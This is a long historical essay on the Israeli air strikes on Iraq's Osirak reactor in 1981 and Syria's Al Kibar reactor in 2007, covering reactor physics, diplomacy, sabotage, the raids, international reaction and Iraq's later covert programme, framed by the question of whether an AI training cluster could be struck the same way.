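# The Israeli strikes on Osirak (1981) and Al Kibar (2007), and whether a single AI training cluster could be struck the same way

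## Why a reactor can be a single target

Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Both raids were single-facility strikes, in which Israel deliberately left the rest of the country's forces, industry and leadership alone.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The bombing took less than 90 seconds, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2004). *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) reports that it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. It continued its nuclear work in secret and expanded it.

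On 6 September 2007 Israeli warplanes destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Most writers call the site Al Kibar, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, calls it Dair Alzour. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a page by the Washington-based Nuclear Threat Initiative, records little Syrian response beyond a quiet protest about airspace. Syria did not strike back, and nobody has shown that it built another reactor. After the Syrian ruler Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and in September 2026 the IAEA reported that the old government had been building a reactor there (Zappei and Colborne 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

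Israel's raids on Osirak and Al Kibar were much alike, as were the buildings they hit, but the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes then went in opposite directions. The reasons matter now because some writers on AI policy propose a similarly narrow strike on a rival's AI training cluster, a large group of linked AI chips in one place. Part of the explanation lies in the target itself. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria each had one main "chokepoint" facility, so Israel had to destroy only that one to delay either programme.

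### Two routes to a bomb

*Findings on Plutonium* (Edwards, 1998) reprints a 1977 statement by an American study group that a weapon can use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then separated in a chemical plant.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The enrichment route raises the share of uranium-235 and needs no reactor. The plutonium route uses the uranium-238, some of which absorbs neutrons inside a running reactor and decays within days into plutonium-239. Technicians then remove the fuel and reprocess it, dissolving it to separate the plutonium. Fuel for weapons plutonium stays in the reactor for two to three months, against about three years for ordinary power-station fuel, according to the World Nuclear Association.

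Most parts of a plutonium programme are replaceable or easy to hide, but the reactor is neither. It is one heavily shielded structure that depends on a supply of cooling water and takes years and a great deal of money to build. A government cannot easily split it into many small reactors, because a reactor running on natural uranium needs tens of tonnes of fuel in one place to sustain a chain reaction. Syria hid what its building was for, but it could not hide the building itself or move it. Even after Syria bulldozed the ruins, the cooling system remained. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors who visited in August 2026 found the excavated pipework and its surroundings consistent with a reactor.

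Osirak and Al Kibar were such attractive targets because each was a bottleneck and very slow to replace. Other bottlenecks can recover from an attack. In the Second World War the Allies believed that Germany's bomb project depended on one heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. Their first commando raid, in 1942, failed. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and, by Fuhrmann's account, set production back by a few months. The following year, saboteurs had to sink a ferry carrying the heavy water.

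Enrichment once had the same weakness. The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge forced uranium gas through porous barriers. According to Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, it covered forty-four acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 workers at its peak, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Nobody could have hidden another plant like it. The gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards, made much smaller plants possible. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a few dozen people could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. A lecturer in a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives a slightly larger size of 25,000 square feet, about that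 of a school gymnasium, with the power use of an office building that size.

The cafeteria figure slightly understates the difficulty for a newcomer, since a country still has to master centrifuges. Kemp thinks this difficulty no longer offers much protection, and that even developing countries may already have the skill. Secrecy is a real concern for inspectors. In September 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described an Iranian site whose halls may lie 260 to 330 feet underground. Iran had announced it as a centrifuge assembly plant, but some analysts suspected covert enrichment, and the IAEA had never been inside.

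Enrichment programmes are not always hidden. Pakistan concentrated its effort at a plant at Kahuta, whose location other governments knew, and Indian leaders planned more than once in the 1980s to bomb it. The difference from the reactor route is that a state enriching uranium can choose to duplicate, bury or scatter its plants. Well before the attacks on Iran of 2025 and 2026, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set the programme back significantly, and he could list only the ones he knew of.

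### How much plutonium one reactor makes

The value of a reactor as a target depends on its output, which anyone can estimate from its size:

plutonium per year (grams) ≈ thermal power (megawatts) × full-power days per year × 0.9

Thermal power is a reactor's heat output, roughly three times the electrical output of a power station. The factor for natural-uranium fuel is 0.9 grams per megawatt-day because splitting about one gram of uranium-235 releases one megawatt-day of heat, and in such a reactor each split atom leads, on average, to slightly less than one new atom of plutonium.

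Historical figures fall on both sides of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Milan, in *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*, quotes the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak, who round it to one gram. Their example, the first large American reactor at Hanford, made roughly 100 kilograms a year at 250 megawatts, or about 1.1 grams per megawatt-day if it ran all year. The Soviet Union's first production reactor made up to 130 or 140 grams a day at between 140 and 190 megawatts, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010), or 0.7 to 1.0 grams per megawatt-day. The Arms Control Association's *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor* cites an American estimate of 10 to 13 kilograms a year for a suspected 50-megawatt reactor in Algeria. At 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, that would take 220 to 290 days a year at full power,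 which is plausible.

Inspectors use the IAEA's "significant quantity" to estimate how many bombs a given amount of nuclear material could make. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which it cannot exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive, and sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so a bomb can contain less. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) sets out to correct the mistake of reading them as minimums, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Garwin and Charpak estimate that a bomb contains about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

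According to leaks from American and Israeli officials, the Syrian reactor was a copy of a North Korean one that NTI rates at 25 megawatts. Running every day of the year, it would have made 25 × 365 × 0.9, or about 8,200 grams, of plutonium. That is almost exactly one significant quantity, which fits the IAEA view, reported by NTI, that research reactors below 25 megawatts cannot make one. If it ran for 300 days, the total would drop to 6.75 kilograms. NTI's estimate of one or two weapons a year therefore looks about right, and the range depends mostly on how much plutonium one assumes a weapon needs. The formula fits Osirak badly because France designed that reactor for highly enriched uranium, which contains little uranium-238. Any plutonium would have come from extra uranium placed in or around the core, and analysts have disagreed widely about how much plutonium that would have produced.

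Syria kept its uranium after the raid but lost the reactor that could have made bomb material from it. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria in 2026, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods that Syria had made itself, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so Syria had kept about seven. Natural uranium metal has to go through a reactor or an enrichment plant before it can be used in a weapon, and the stockpile was no use as bomb material for nearly nineteen years after the raid.

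### Why attackers want to strike before start-up

Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but a reactor that has been running contains the fragments of split atoms. Some of these, including iodine-131 and caesium-137, can travel far on the wind if bombs open the core. An attacker who waits until then may contaminate civilians, perhaps in countries outside the conflict, and give the attacked state a much larger grievance than the loss of a building. Damage to the power supply can also be dangerous, because a reactor's fuel needs cooling even after operators shut it down. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) described a drone strike on 17 May that damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed backup diesel generators.

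Strictly, the threshold is start-up, since unirradiated fuel rods add little to the hazard. But planners tend to treat fuel loading as the deadline because it is the last big step before start-up.

A second, less discussed reason to strike before start-up is that a running reactor produces plutonium, which can be moved elsewhere. A later raid could destroy the reactor but miss the plutonium. The IAEA estimates that a state with its processing plants built and tested would need one to three months to turn plutonium in used fuel into metal parts for a weapon, and only seven to ten days if it already had the metal.

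Together these give the attacker a clear date, which most disputes over weapons programmes lack. Al Kibar seems to have been close to that date when Israel struck it. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that the reactor "was almost completed", and an opinion piece, The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, places the strike just before start-up. The rods are further evidence that start-up was near, although a stock of fuel alone does not establish a start-up date.

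The deadline forces a decision before the reactor has made any plutonium, when the evidence about its purpose is thinnest. Osirak was a civilian research reactor under IAEA inspection. Liechtenstein reports that Grossi told reporters "intentions cannot be judged" in the Syrian case, even though that reactor was undeclared and well suited to making bomb material. Not every attacker observes the deadline. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, decades after it had started running, and missed by a wide margin.

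### Preventive strikes and limited aims

A pre-emptive strike responds to an imminent attack, while a preventive strike responds to a danger that the striking state expects to grow. Writers often confuse the two terms. In Fuhrmann's own study, the publisher's preface uses "preemptive" throughout, while he writes "preventive". His term is the right one, because in his judgement neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of building a weapon when Israel attacked. A reactor's start-up date can make a preventive strike feel pre-emptive, but the imminent event is the start-up rather than an attack.

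The label matters because governments generally accept a right to stop an imminent attack but not a distant one. George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb Al Kibar partly for this reason. In his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, he called the military side straightforward but worried that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback."

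The two Israeli raids had more limited aims than most other attacks on nuclear sites. Israel wanted only to destroy the target, and tried to make that clear to the other side. By contrast, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors while already at war, so neither had any reason to see a strike on a reactor as a one-off attack. Iranian jets hit Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, on their way home from another bombing mission, and did minor damage. From 1984 Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr as part of a campaign against Iranian industry.

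An attacker may say its aims are limited, but the conflict stays limited only if the other side believes this and chooses not to escalate. India's plan to strike Kahuta also targeted a single plant, yet Fuhrmann thinks that war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, "and perhaps likely", if Indira Gandhi had carried it out.

### Two measures of success

People who disagree about whether the Osirak raid succeeded are often judging it by different standards. Some look at whether Iraq retaliated, and others at whether it went on to pursue a bomb anyway.

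Neither raid drew much retaliation. Iraq sent no aircraft or missiles in reply in 1981, and it showed little interest when Libya proposed a joint revenge raid on Israel's reactor at Dimona. Iraq did fire Scuds at Israel in 1991, but as part of the Gulf War.

On the second, Ford, a US Air Force major who interviewed Israeli participants, credits the Osirak raid with buying Israel at least five to ten years. He also finds that Saddam Hussein never gave up the goal and only changed his methods, and he expects a country in that position to restart "as soon as it clears the rubble". As far as anyone has shown, Syria did not restart after the Al Kibar strike. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board declared Syria no longer in breach of its obligations, ending a finding of breach that had stood since 2011 (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

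The second measure is much harder to judge than the first. Retaliation usually comes within weeks if it comes at all. Ford's estimate of five to ten years depends on how far Iraq would have got with its reactor intact, which nobody can observe. A government that responds to a raid by hiding its work also hides the evidence that would show the raid had failed.

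## The strike on Osirak in June 1981

Iraq did not hide Osirak, and French technicians were working on the site. Israel feared what Iraq might do with the reactor once it was running.

### What France sold

The Soviet Union supplied Iraq with a small research reactor in 1968. In 1969 Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Around the end of 1974 it asked France for a larger reactor. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq wanted a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt Osiris-model research reactor, which is less efficient at making plutonium, and a smaller reactor called Isis. The French combined the names Osiris and Iraq to get "Osiraq",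 according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. The Iraqis called the reactor Tammuz, after the month in which the Baath Party took power in 1968.

Ford finds the order suspicious because a country that wanted electricity could have bought one of the newer power reactors that France was building, and Iraq showed no interest in them. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said in September 1975 that the deal was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". According to Reiter, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, after he had become president. Specialists still disagree about whether this reactor could have given him one. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes declassified American papers which suggest that the European suppliers had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions.

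France had contracted to supply fuel enriched to 93 per cent uranium-235, which is weapons-grade. In the late 1970s it developed a substitute called Caramel, eventually enriched to only 7 per cent, and tried to supply that instead, but Iraq refused. Caramel was not yet commercially available, so France kept to the contract and shipped about 12 kilograms of the highly enriched fuel in 1980.

By 1981 the Tuwaitha research centre, about ten miles south-east of Baghdad, had the Soviet reactor, the two French ones and a group of laboratories. Italy had supplied hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians can handle very radioactive material such as used reactor fuel. Ford thinks Iraq could only have wanted these to extract plutonium, but research centres also use them to make medical isotopes. Reiter points out that foreign technicians regularly worked near Iraq's hot cells and would have noticed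 any plutonium extraction.

### Diplomacy and sabotage

Israel objected before France signed the reactor deal. Ford's chronology, which he takes largely from a book by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon, begins in April 1975, when Foreign Minister Yigal Alon took Israel's worries to Paris. French leaders told him that France, though not then a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would behave as if it were. Israeli ministers and ambassadors raised the matter repeatedly over the next six years and got much the same answer. In July 1977 the Israeli ambassador asked France to send Caramel fuel, and was told that it was untested and was not what Iraq had ordered. In July 1980 the French ambassador to Israel argued that Iraq would be mad to use a bomb, because Jews and Arabs lived so close together in Israel that it would kill many thousands of Arabs.

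Other governments did not help either. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, declined to intercede with France. In 1977, before the Iranian revolution, a senior Iranian official told Alon that he knew what Iraq was doing but would not help raise the alarm because he feared drawing attention to Iran's own similar plans.

Israel put most of its hope in the United States. On 17 July 1980 the prime minister, Menachem Begin, summoned the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to his home. According to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, Begin gave him an "emotional personal message" asking President Carter to do everything possible to stop further shipments of enriched uranium. Lewis warned Carter that month that Israel was considering a strike if American pressure on France and Italy failed, according to an American memorandum published by the National Security Archive.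 The possibility of a strike was also public, since the Boston Globe had raised it on 20 July and Begin's cabinet had just approved a publicity campaign about the reactor.

After Carter lost the election, the Reagan administration did not pick the matter up. Two days after the raid, the US Embassy in Tel Aviv (1981) cabled Washington that the dialogue had lapsed after December, that neither Begin nor the Americans had pressed to revive it, and that this might have contributed to the decision to strike. When Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, visited Israel in April 1981, he could only confirm that the United States had failed to stop the French and Italian deliveries.

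Somebody was also using force against the project. On 6 April 1979 an explosion at La Seyne-sur-Mer damaged the two reactor cores before France could ship them. An unknown "French Ecological Group" claimed responsibility, and European authorities blamed Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Reiter attributes the explosion to Israeli agents without qualification. He places it near Toulouse, probably a slip for Toulon, which is next to La Seyne. In June 1980 Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian engineer working for Iraq, was murdered in his Paris hotel room. The French police attributed the murder to robbery. That August three bombs exploded at the Italian company making the hot cells, and scientists and technicians on the project received threatening letters.

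Nobody has proved who was responsible for these events, and Iraq's suppliers carried on. Al-Meshad had gone to Paris to oversee the first fuel shipment. IAEA inspectors checked the French fuel when it arrived in Iraq on 28 and 29 June 1980, about two weeks after his death.

### Iran's air raid of September 1980

Iran bombed the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha before Israel did. At dawn on 30 September 1980, eight days into the Iran-Iraq war, four Iranian F-4 Phantoms crossed the border and two of them broke away to attack the centre, according to Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012). The Jewish Virtual Library and Fuhrmann both link the attack to a raid on a nearby power plant, so it is not clear how much the reactor mattered to Iran's plan. Eyewitnesses reported that two bombs hit the dome and bounced off. Other bombs damaged the cooling plant and the radioactive waste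 building. An Iranian pilot complained that his side might as well have dropped "a sack of rocks", and the CIA reported on 1 October that "only secondary buildings were hit".

The raid still disrupted the project. Most of the roughly 400 French staff left the country, and Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, saying the building was unsafe. A few French technicians stayed and had access to the fuel, but for part of that autumn the outside world had to rely on them and Iraq to know where the uranium was. When the inspectors returned in January 1981, they found all of it.

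Unredacted also says that Iran probably passed photographs of the reactor to Israel. In its account, an Iranian reconnaissance jet took them on 30 November, and two days later somebody handed a metal briefcase to the crew of an unmarked Boeing 707 in Tehran for delivery to Israel. The story rests on Iranian accounts in a magazine article that gives no sources, so it is best treated as possible rather than probable. Israel had been studying the target since 1977 and did not depend on these photographs.

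### The argument in Begin's cabinet

The Holocaust, in which Begin had lost his parents and most of his family, shaped how he saw Iraq's reactor. Late in 1977 he told his cabinet that Israel could not allow a hostile state in the region to threaten it with nuclear weapons, and the air force began to study a long-range raid. Its existing aircraft could barely reach Baghdad and return. Planners also considered a commando operation, but rejected it because it would have sent well over 200 people more than 1,000 kilometres from home and would probably have killed some of the foreign scientists. An air raid became easier when Israel received F-16s that the United States had built for Iran and could not deliver after the revolution there.

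The cabinet debated the matter in October 1980. On the 14th, Begin favoured a strike but wanted to talk more with the French and the Americans first. Soon afterwards Israel's ambassador in Washington, Ephraim Evron, told him that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting and won a decision in principle to destroy the reactor.

Evron's figure appears to have been badly wrong. At 93 per cent enrichment, 30 kilograms contains about 28 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25. The French delivery, which IAEA inspectors had recorded that June, was about 12.5 kilograms, less than half a significant quantity. Ford does not say how much weight the ministers gave to the number, but they heard it while Iraq was keeping the inspectors away.

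Senior military and intelligence officials opposed the raid. They estimated that Iraq would not have enough material for a weapon until 1985 at the earliest, which left time for other methods. Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor Party, secretly wrote to Begin that "what is intended to prevent can become a catalyst". Begin was also defence minister by then, because Ezer Weizman had resigned, so there was no separate minister around whom opponents might have gathered. Begin eventually limited the final decision to himself, Ariel Sharon and Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir.

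The approaching election explains the timing of the strike much better than the decision to carry it out, although Ford concludes that domestic politics was Begin's main reason for ordering it. In May 1981 Begin was trailing Peres in the polls, and inflation had passed 120 per cent the year before. A poll in the week of the raid showed his approval up by five per cent, and he went on to win. But the cabinet had approved the attack the previous October, and Begin had been worried about the reactor since he took office in 1977. A failed raid would also have ended his political career, so it was a risky way to seek votes.

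The election also gave Begin a less cynical reason to strike when he did. He believed that Peres would never order the strike, even if diplomacy failed, so a Labor victory might have meant no strike at all. Israel also expected the reactor to start up in July or September. One reason to wait was that François Mitterrand had become president of France in May. He was a friend of Peres, had opposed the Iraqi deal, and by Reiter's account was more committed than his predecessors to tightening controls on nuclear exports. Israel struck within weeks of the first real change of government in Paris since the contract, without waiting to see what he would do.

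### Ninety seconds over Tuwaitha

On Sunday 7 June 1981 the eight F-16s took off from Etzion, an Israeli base in the Sinai, escorted by six F-15s. They crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and reached Tuwaitha after an hour and thirty-three minutes. The F-16s dropped sixteen unguided 2,000-pound bombs. American satellite images later confirmed that fourteen struck within thirty feet of the centre of the reactor. One pilot missed. All the aircraft returned. Kroeger, in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, quotes a witness who saw the Iraqi guns and rocket launchers open fire as the planes flew over for the last time and continue for fifteen minutes.

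Israel first said that the attack had killed no more than three people, one of them a French technician, but later accounts give eleven deaths. Far more people could have died on a working day, when many foreigners would have been on the site. Kroeger quotes one person who thought the Israelis had timed the attack perfectly to limit the loss of life.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist with an office at Tuwaitha, wrote in his memoir that the dome was completely gone and the reactor pool "cratered beyond any hope of repair". The bombs also destroyed a hall underneath intended for neutron experiments. Begin later claimed that Iraq had built a fortified plutonium plant thirteen feet below the reactor, but the hall that Reiter describes there could at most have produced plutonium inefficiently.

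Israel destroyed only the larger French reactor at Tuwaitha and left the smaller one, the old Soviet reactor and the Italian laboratories standing. It hit no airfields or ministries, and the raid killed few people with nuclear expertise. It also missed the fuel, the only material on the site already close to usable in a weapon. Gruemm, then the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, reported that two inspectors visited Tuwaitha from 15 to 17 November 1981 and found all 39 French fuel assemblies, containing about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, matching the agency's delivery records. Hamza later put the uranium salvaged from the rubble at 25 kilograms. Unless he was including fuel for the other reactors, the inspectors' count is more reliable, because they had checked the same assemblies twice before.

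Israel had therefore closed off the plutonium route, the slower of the two ways Iraq might have misused the French deal. Converting the fresh fuel to metal would have been quicker, but it would have meant openly breaking with the IAEA and would still have left Iraq with less material than the agency considered necessary for a bomb. The reactor was Israel's bigger long-term worry because it could keep making plutonium for years.

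### Israel claims the raid

The Israeli public, on holiday for Shavuot, heard nothing about the strike for almost 24 hours. Then Israel announced it before Iraq did. Until then Iraq could have kept quiet, or blamed Iran, which had already bombed the site once. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar whom Ford quotes, calls the announcement the second shock for Saddam's regime. Radio Baghdad responded by denouncing Zionism for three days, and Saddam said nothing in public for ten days. In 2007 Israel did not announce its strike, which left Syria able to deny it.

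In its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), the Israeli government said its reliable sources had shown that Iraq had designed the reactor, despite its disguise, to make atomic bombs and that Israel would be their target. Begin had already set out the underlying policy, now known as the Begin Doctrine, in his cabinet. In Ford's wording, Israel will under no circumstances allow a neighbouring state "on terms of belligerency" with it to build a reactor that threatens its survival.

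The doctrine was both a justification and a warning to other governments in the region. Ford stresses that the warning also gave every other government with nuclear ambitions a reason to build several plants and bury them, since it could expect Israel to bomb a single visible one.

Israel also argued that the attack was lawful. Iraq had never signed an armistice after the war of 1948 and still considered itself at war, so Israel saw the raid as part of an existing conflict. Some lawyers appealed to anticipatory self-defence, which applies only when an attack is imminent. The raid fits that standard poorly, because Israel had discussed it for months and its own experts thought a bomb was at least four years away. Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor, rejected both arguments but defended the strike as an act on behalf of the international community. His reasoning would let any state claim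 to act for the world, and the UN Security Council showed no sign of accepting it.

### Condemnation without punishment

On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and France, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, told Israel to refrain from such acts or threats in future, and called the raid a serious threat to the whole IAEA inspection system. It noted that Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, and asked Israel to open its nuclear sites to the agency. It also found Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" for the destruction, but named no sum or means of collecting one and imposed no sanctions.

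Washington had aimed for this outcome. According to *The Osirak Air Raid*, from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, Reagan on 12 June approved Haig's plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". Iraq made that easier by not insisting on a harsher text, which would have forced the Americans to use their veto. The scholar Ghassan Bishara called Iraq's restraint puzzling. The most likely explanation is that Iraq, deep in its war with Iran, cared more about American goodwill than about a symbolic gesture.

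The dispute lasted longer at the IAEA. On 12 June the IAEA's board condemned Israel and recommended that the agency's general conference consider suspending Israel's membership rights. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, the United States walked out of the agency when the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in September 1982, and did not resume full participation until February 1983.

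The only material penalty came from the United States. American law allowed Israel to use its F-16s only for legitimate self-defence, and the Reagan administration held back four more of them while it reviewed whether the raid qualified. It also restricted Israel's access to satellite images for some months. The secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, wanted a tough response. But officials soon learned from Lewis's cables how often Israel had warned the previous administration, which made their anger harder to sustain. About a week after the raid, the national security adviser, Richard Allen, told Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken the law and could treat the matter as political. Israel's bombing of Beirut in July prolonged the delay, and the administration released the aircraft in August.

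The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes how a raid that had met almost universal condemnation soon came to look like proof that force could stop a nuclear programme with few consequences for the attacker. The raid gained that reputation in large part because Iraq did not retaliate.

### Why Iraq did not strike back

The usual explanation for why Iraq did not retaliate is its war with Iran, and for 1981 it is a good one. Iraq needed its aircraft, money and foreign support for that war, and opening a second front against the strongest air force in the region would have been reckless.

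Iraq also lacked the means to retaliate. The two countries share no border, and the Israeli air force had needed four years of planning, new aircraft and months of practice to carry out one raid at that distance. Israel had about 650 aircraft, including the only F-15s and F-16s in the region. Iraq had over 400 attack aircraft in 1979, none of them comparable, and they would have had to get through Israeli defences already on alert. Its Scud missiles had a range of about 300 kilometres, too short to reach Israel from Iraqi territory. Even a successful raid would have invited a second Israeli attack on targets that mattered more to Saddam than a research reactor.

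Saddam could also tolerate the loss. Ford borrows from Patrick Morgan, a specialist in deterrence, the idea that governments can bear a blow that does not threaten their hold on power. Ford uses it to explain why the raid failed to change Saddam's mind about nuclear weapons, but it explains his restraint equally well. Most Iraqis hardly knew what Tuwaitha was for, and the war gave them more pressing concerns. Iraq even gained something after the raid, as Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for a new reactor and relations with Washington improved. Other Arab governments denounced Israel in public, though in Ford's view none of them privately wanted Iraq to have the bomb.

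These reasons overlap, and the war with Iran cannot fully explain why Iraq did not avenge the reactor. That war ended in August 1988, and by then Iraq had longer-range versions of the Scud that could reach Israel from Iraq's western desert. Yet for more than two years before the Gulf War, it chose not to use them.

### The missiles of 1991

Iraq did not attack Israel until January 1991, when it began firing these missiles at Israeli cities. The timing suggests that this was not a late reply to Osirak. Iraq fired the day after an American-led coalition began bombing it to force it out of Kuwait, and it fired at Saudi Arabia as well. It evidently wanted to provoke Israel into joining the war, which might have driven the Arab states out of the coalition. Saddam would have had that motive even if Israel had never struck the reactor.

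Iraq's attempt to hit Israel's own reactor at Dimona is the best evidence that it wanted revenge for the 1981 strike. Iraq had no military need to destroy the reactor, which was an obvious target in return for Osirak. The 1981 strike may well have influenced the choice of target, but coalition aircraft had also bombed Tuwaitha a few weeks before the missile attack, which gave Saddam another reason to retaliate.

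## What Iraq's nuclear programme did after the strike

Defenders of the Osirak raid say that it denied Saddam Hussein a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War of 1991. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as many as fifteen years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argues more cautiously that the raid only delayed Iraq, but for just long enough, because Iraq then lost a war and had to accept inspections before it could finish a bomb.

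Reiter, who collects these statements, thinks they are all mistaken. He argues that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, that any cheating would probably have ended Iraq's supply of French fuel, and that the raid may have made Saddam more committed to a bomb. Betts, a professor of international security at Columbia University, goes further in *The Osirak fallacy* and finds "no evidence" that the raid delayed Iraq at all.

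In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) draws on Iraqi sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003. She concludes that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Both can be true, since a government can want a bomb more and still take longer to get one. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

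### What existed before June 1981

Few people dispute that Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid, since he had said so publicly in 1975. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq was doing very little to build one. *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (Shepard, 2011) quotes a 2010 column in which she wrote that Iraq had no dedicated organisation, staff or funding for nuclear weapons before June 1981. She called the effort before the raid "both directionless and disorganized" in an article quoted by USC Dornsife.

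The main evidence against her is Saddam's reported order of December 1979 to build a weapon. Reiter takes this from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, the Iraqi scientist who also described the wrecked reactor, but Hamza's reliability is disputed. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who later ran the weapons programme, called him a "professional liar". Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, says Hamza did hardly any weapons research. Khadduri claims the weapons programme began only after the raid, which Reiter thinks is probably an overstatement too.

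Some better evidence does not depend on Hamza. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Iraqi scientists worked out in the second half of 1979 how much plutonium Osirak could make in a year. Iraq declared this to inspectors, while denying that it had meant to make any secretly. Albright, who took part in the inspections after the Gulf War, also found that Iraqi scientists had been looking at ways to enrich uranium before the raid, and had started a rudimentary laser project in the 1970s. They already had the ideas, but no orders from the leadership to spend heavily on them.

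### The decision to go underground

In September 1981, three months after the strike, Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. According to Jafar's memoir, Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter the Israelis and would build the weapon in secret. By the end of the year Iraq had formally decided to enrich uranium and had set up an Office of Studies and Development under Jafar to do it. Jafar later told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst and that he could not have carried out the enrichment programme without it.

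His testimony is the most direct support for Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion, and he was in a position to know. But he also had a motive, because Iraq had by then lost a war and was trying to explain a large illegal programme to inspectors, and it was convenient to call that programme a response to an Israeli attack. The timing is harder to dismiss, since Iraq had spent years on the French reactor without setting up a weapons organisation but had one three months after losing the reactor.

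Jafar also persuaded Saddam not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them", he is supposed to have said. As a member, Iraq could show IAEA inspectors the ruins of Osirak and let everyone conclude that it had given up its nuclear ambitions. According to a former weapons inspector whom Reiter cites, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their plants and to build walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the frame standing. Iraq also studied putting reactors underground. Iraqi officials told inspectors that the only purpose was protection from air attack and that they dropped the idea because it cost too much, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996).

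The usual figures for the programme's growth are 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Reiter takes them from Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza, so they need some caution. The staffing figure has some support from the CIA, which told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, though that count includes more than scientists. The $10 billion is more doubtful. Albright puts the cost of the enrichment work, probably the most expensive part, at more than $1 billion, which leaves much of the total unaccounted for. The programme certainly grew, but "more than fifteenfold" is more precise than the evidence allows.

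### Five ways to enrich uranium

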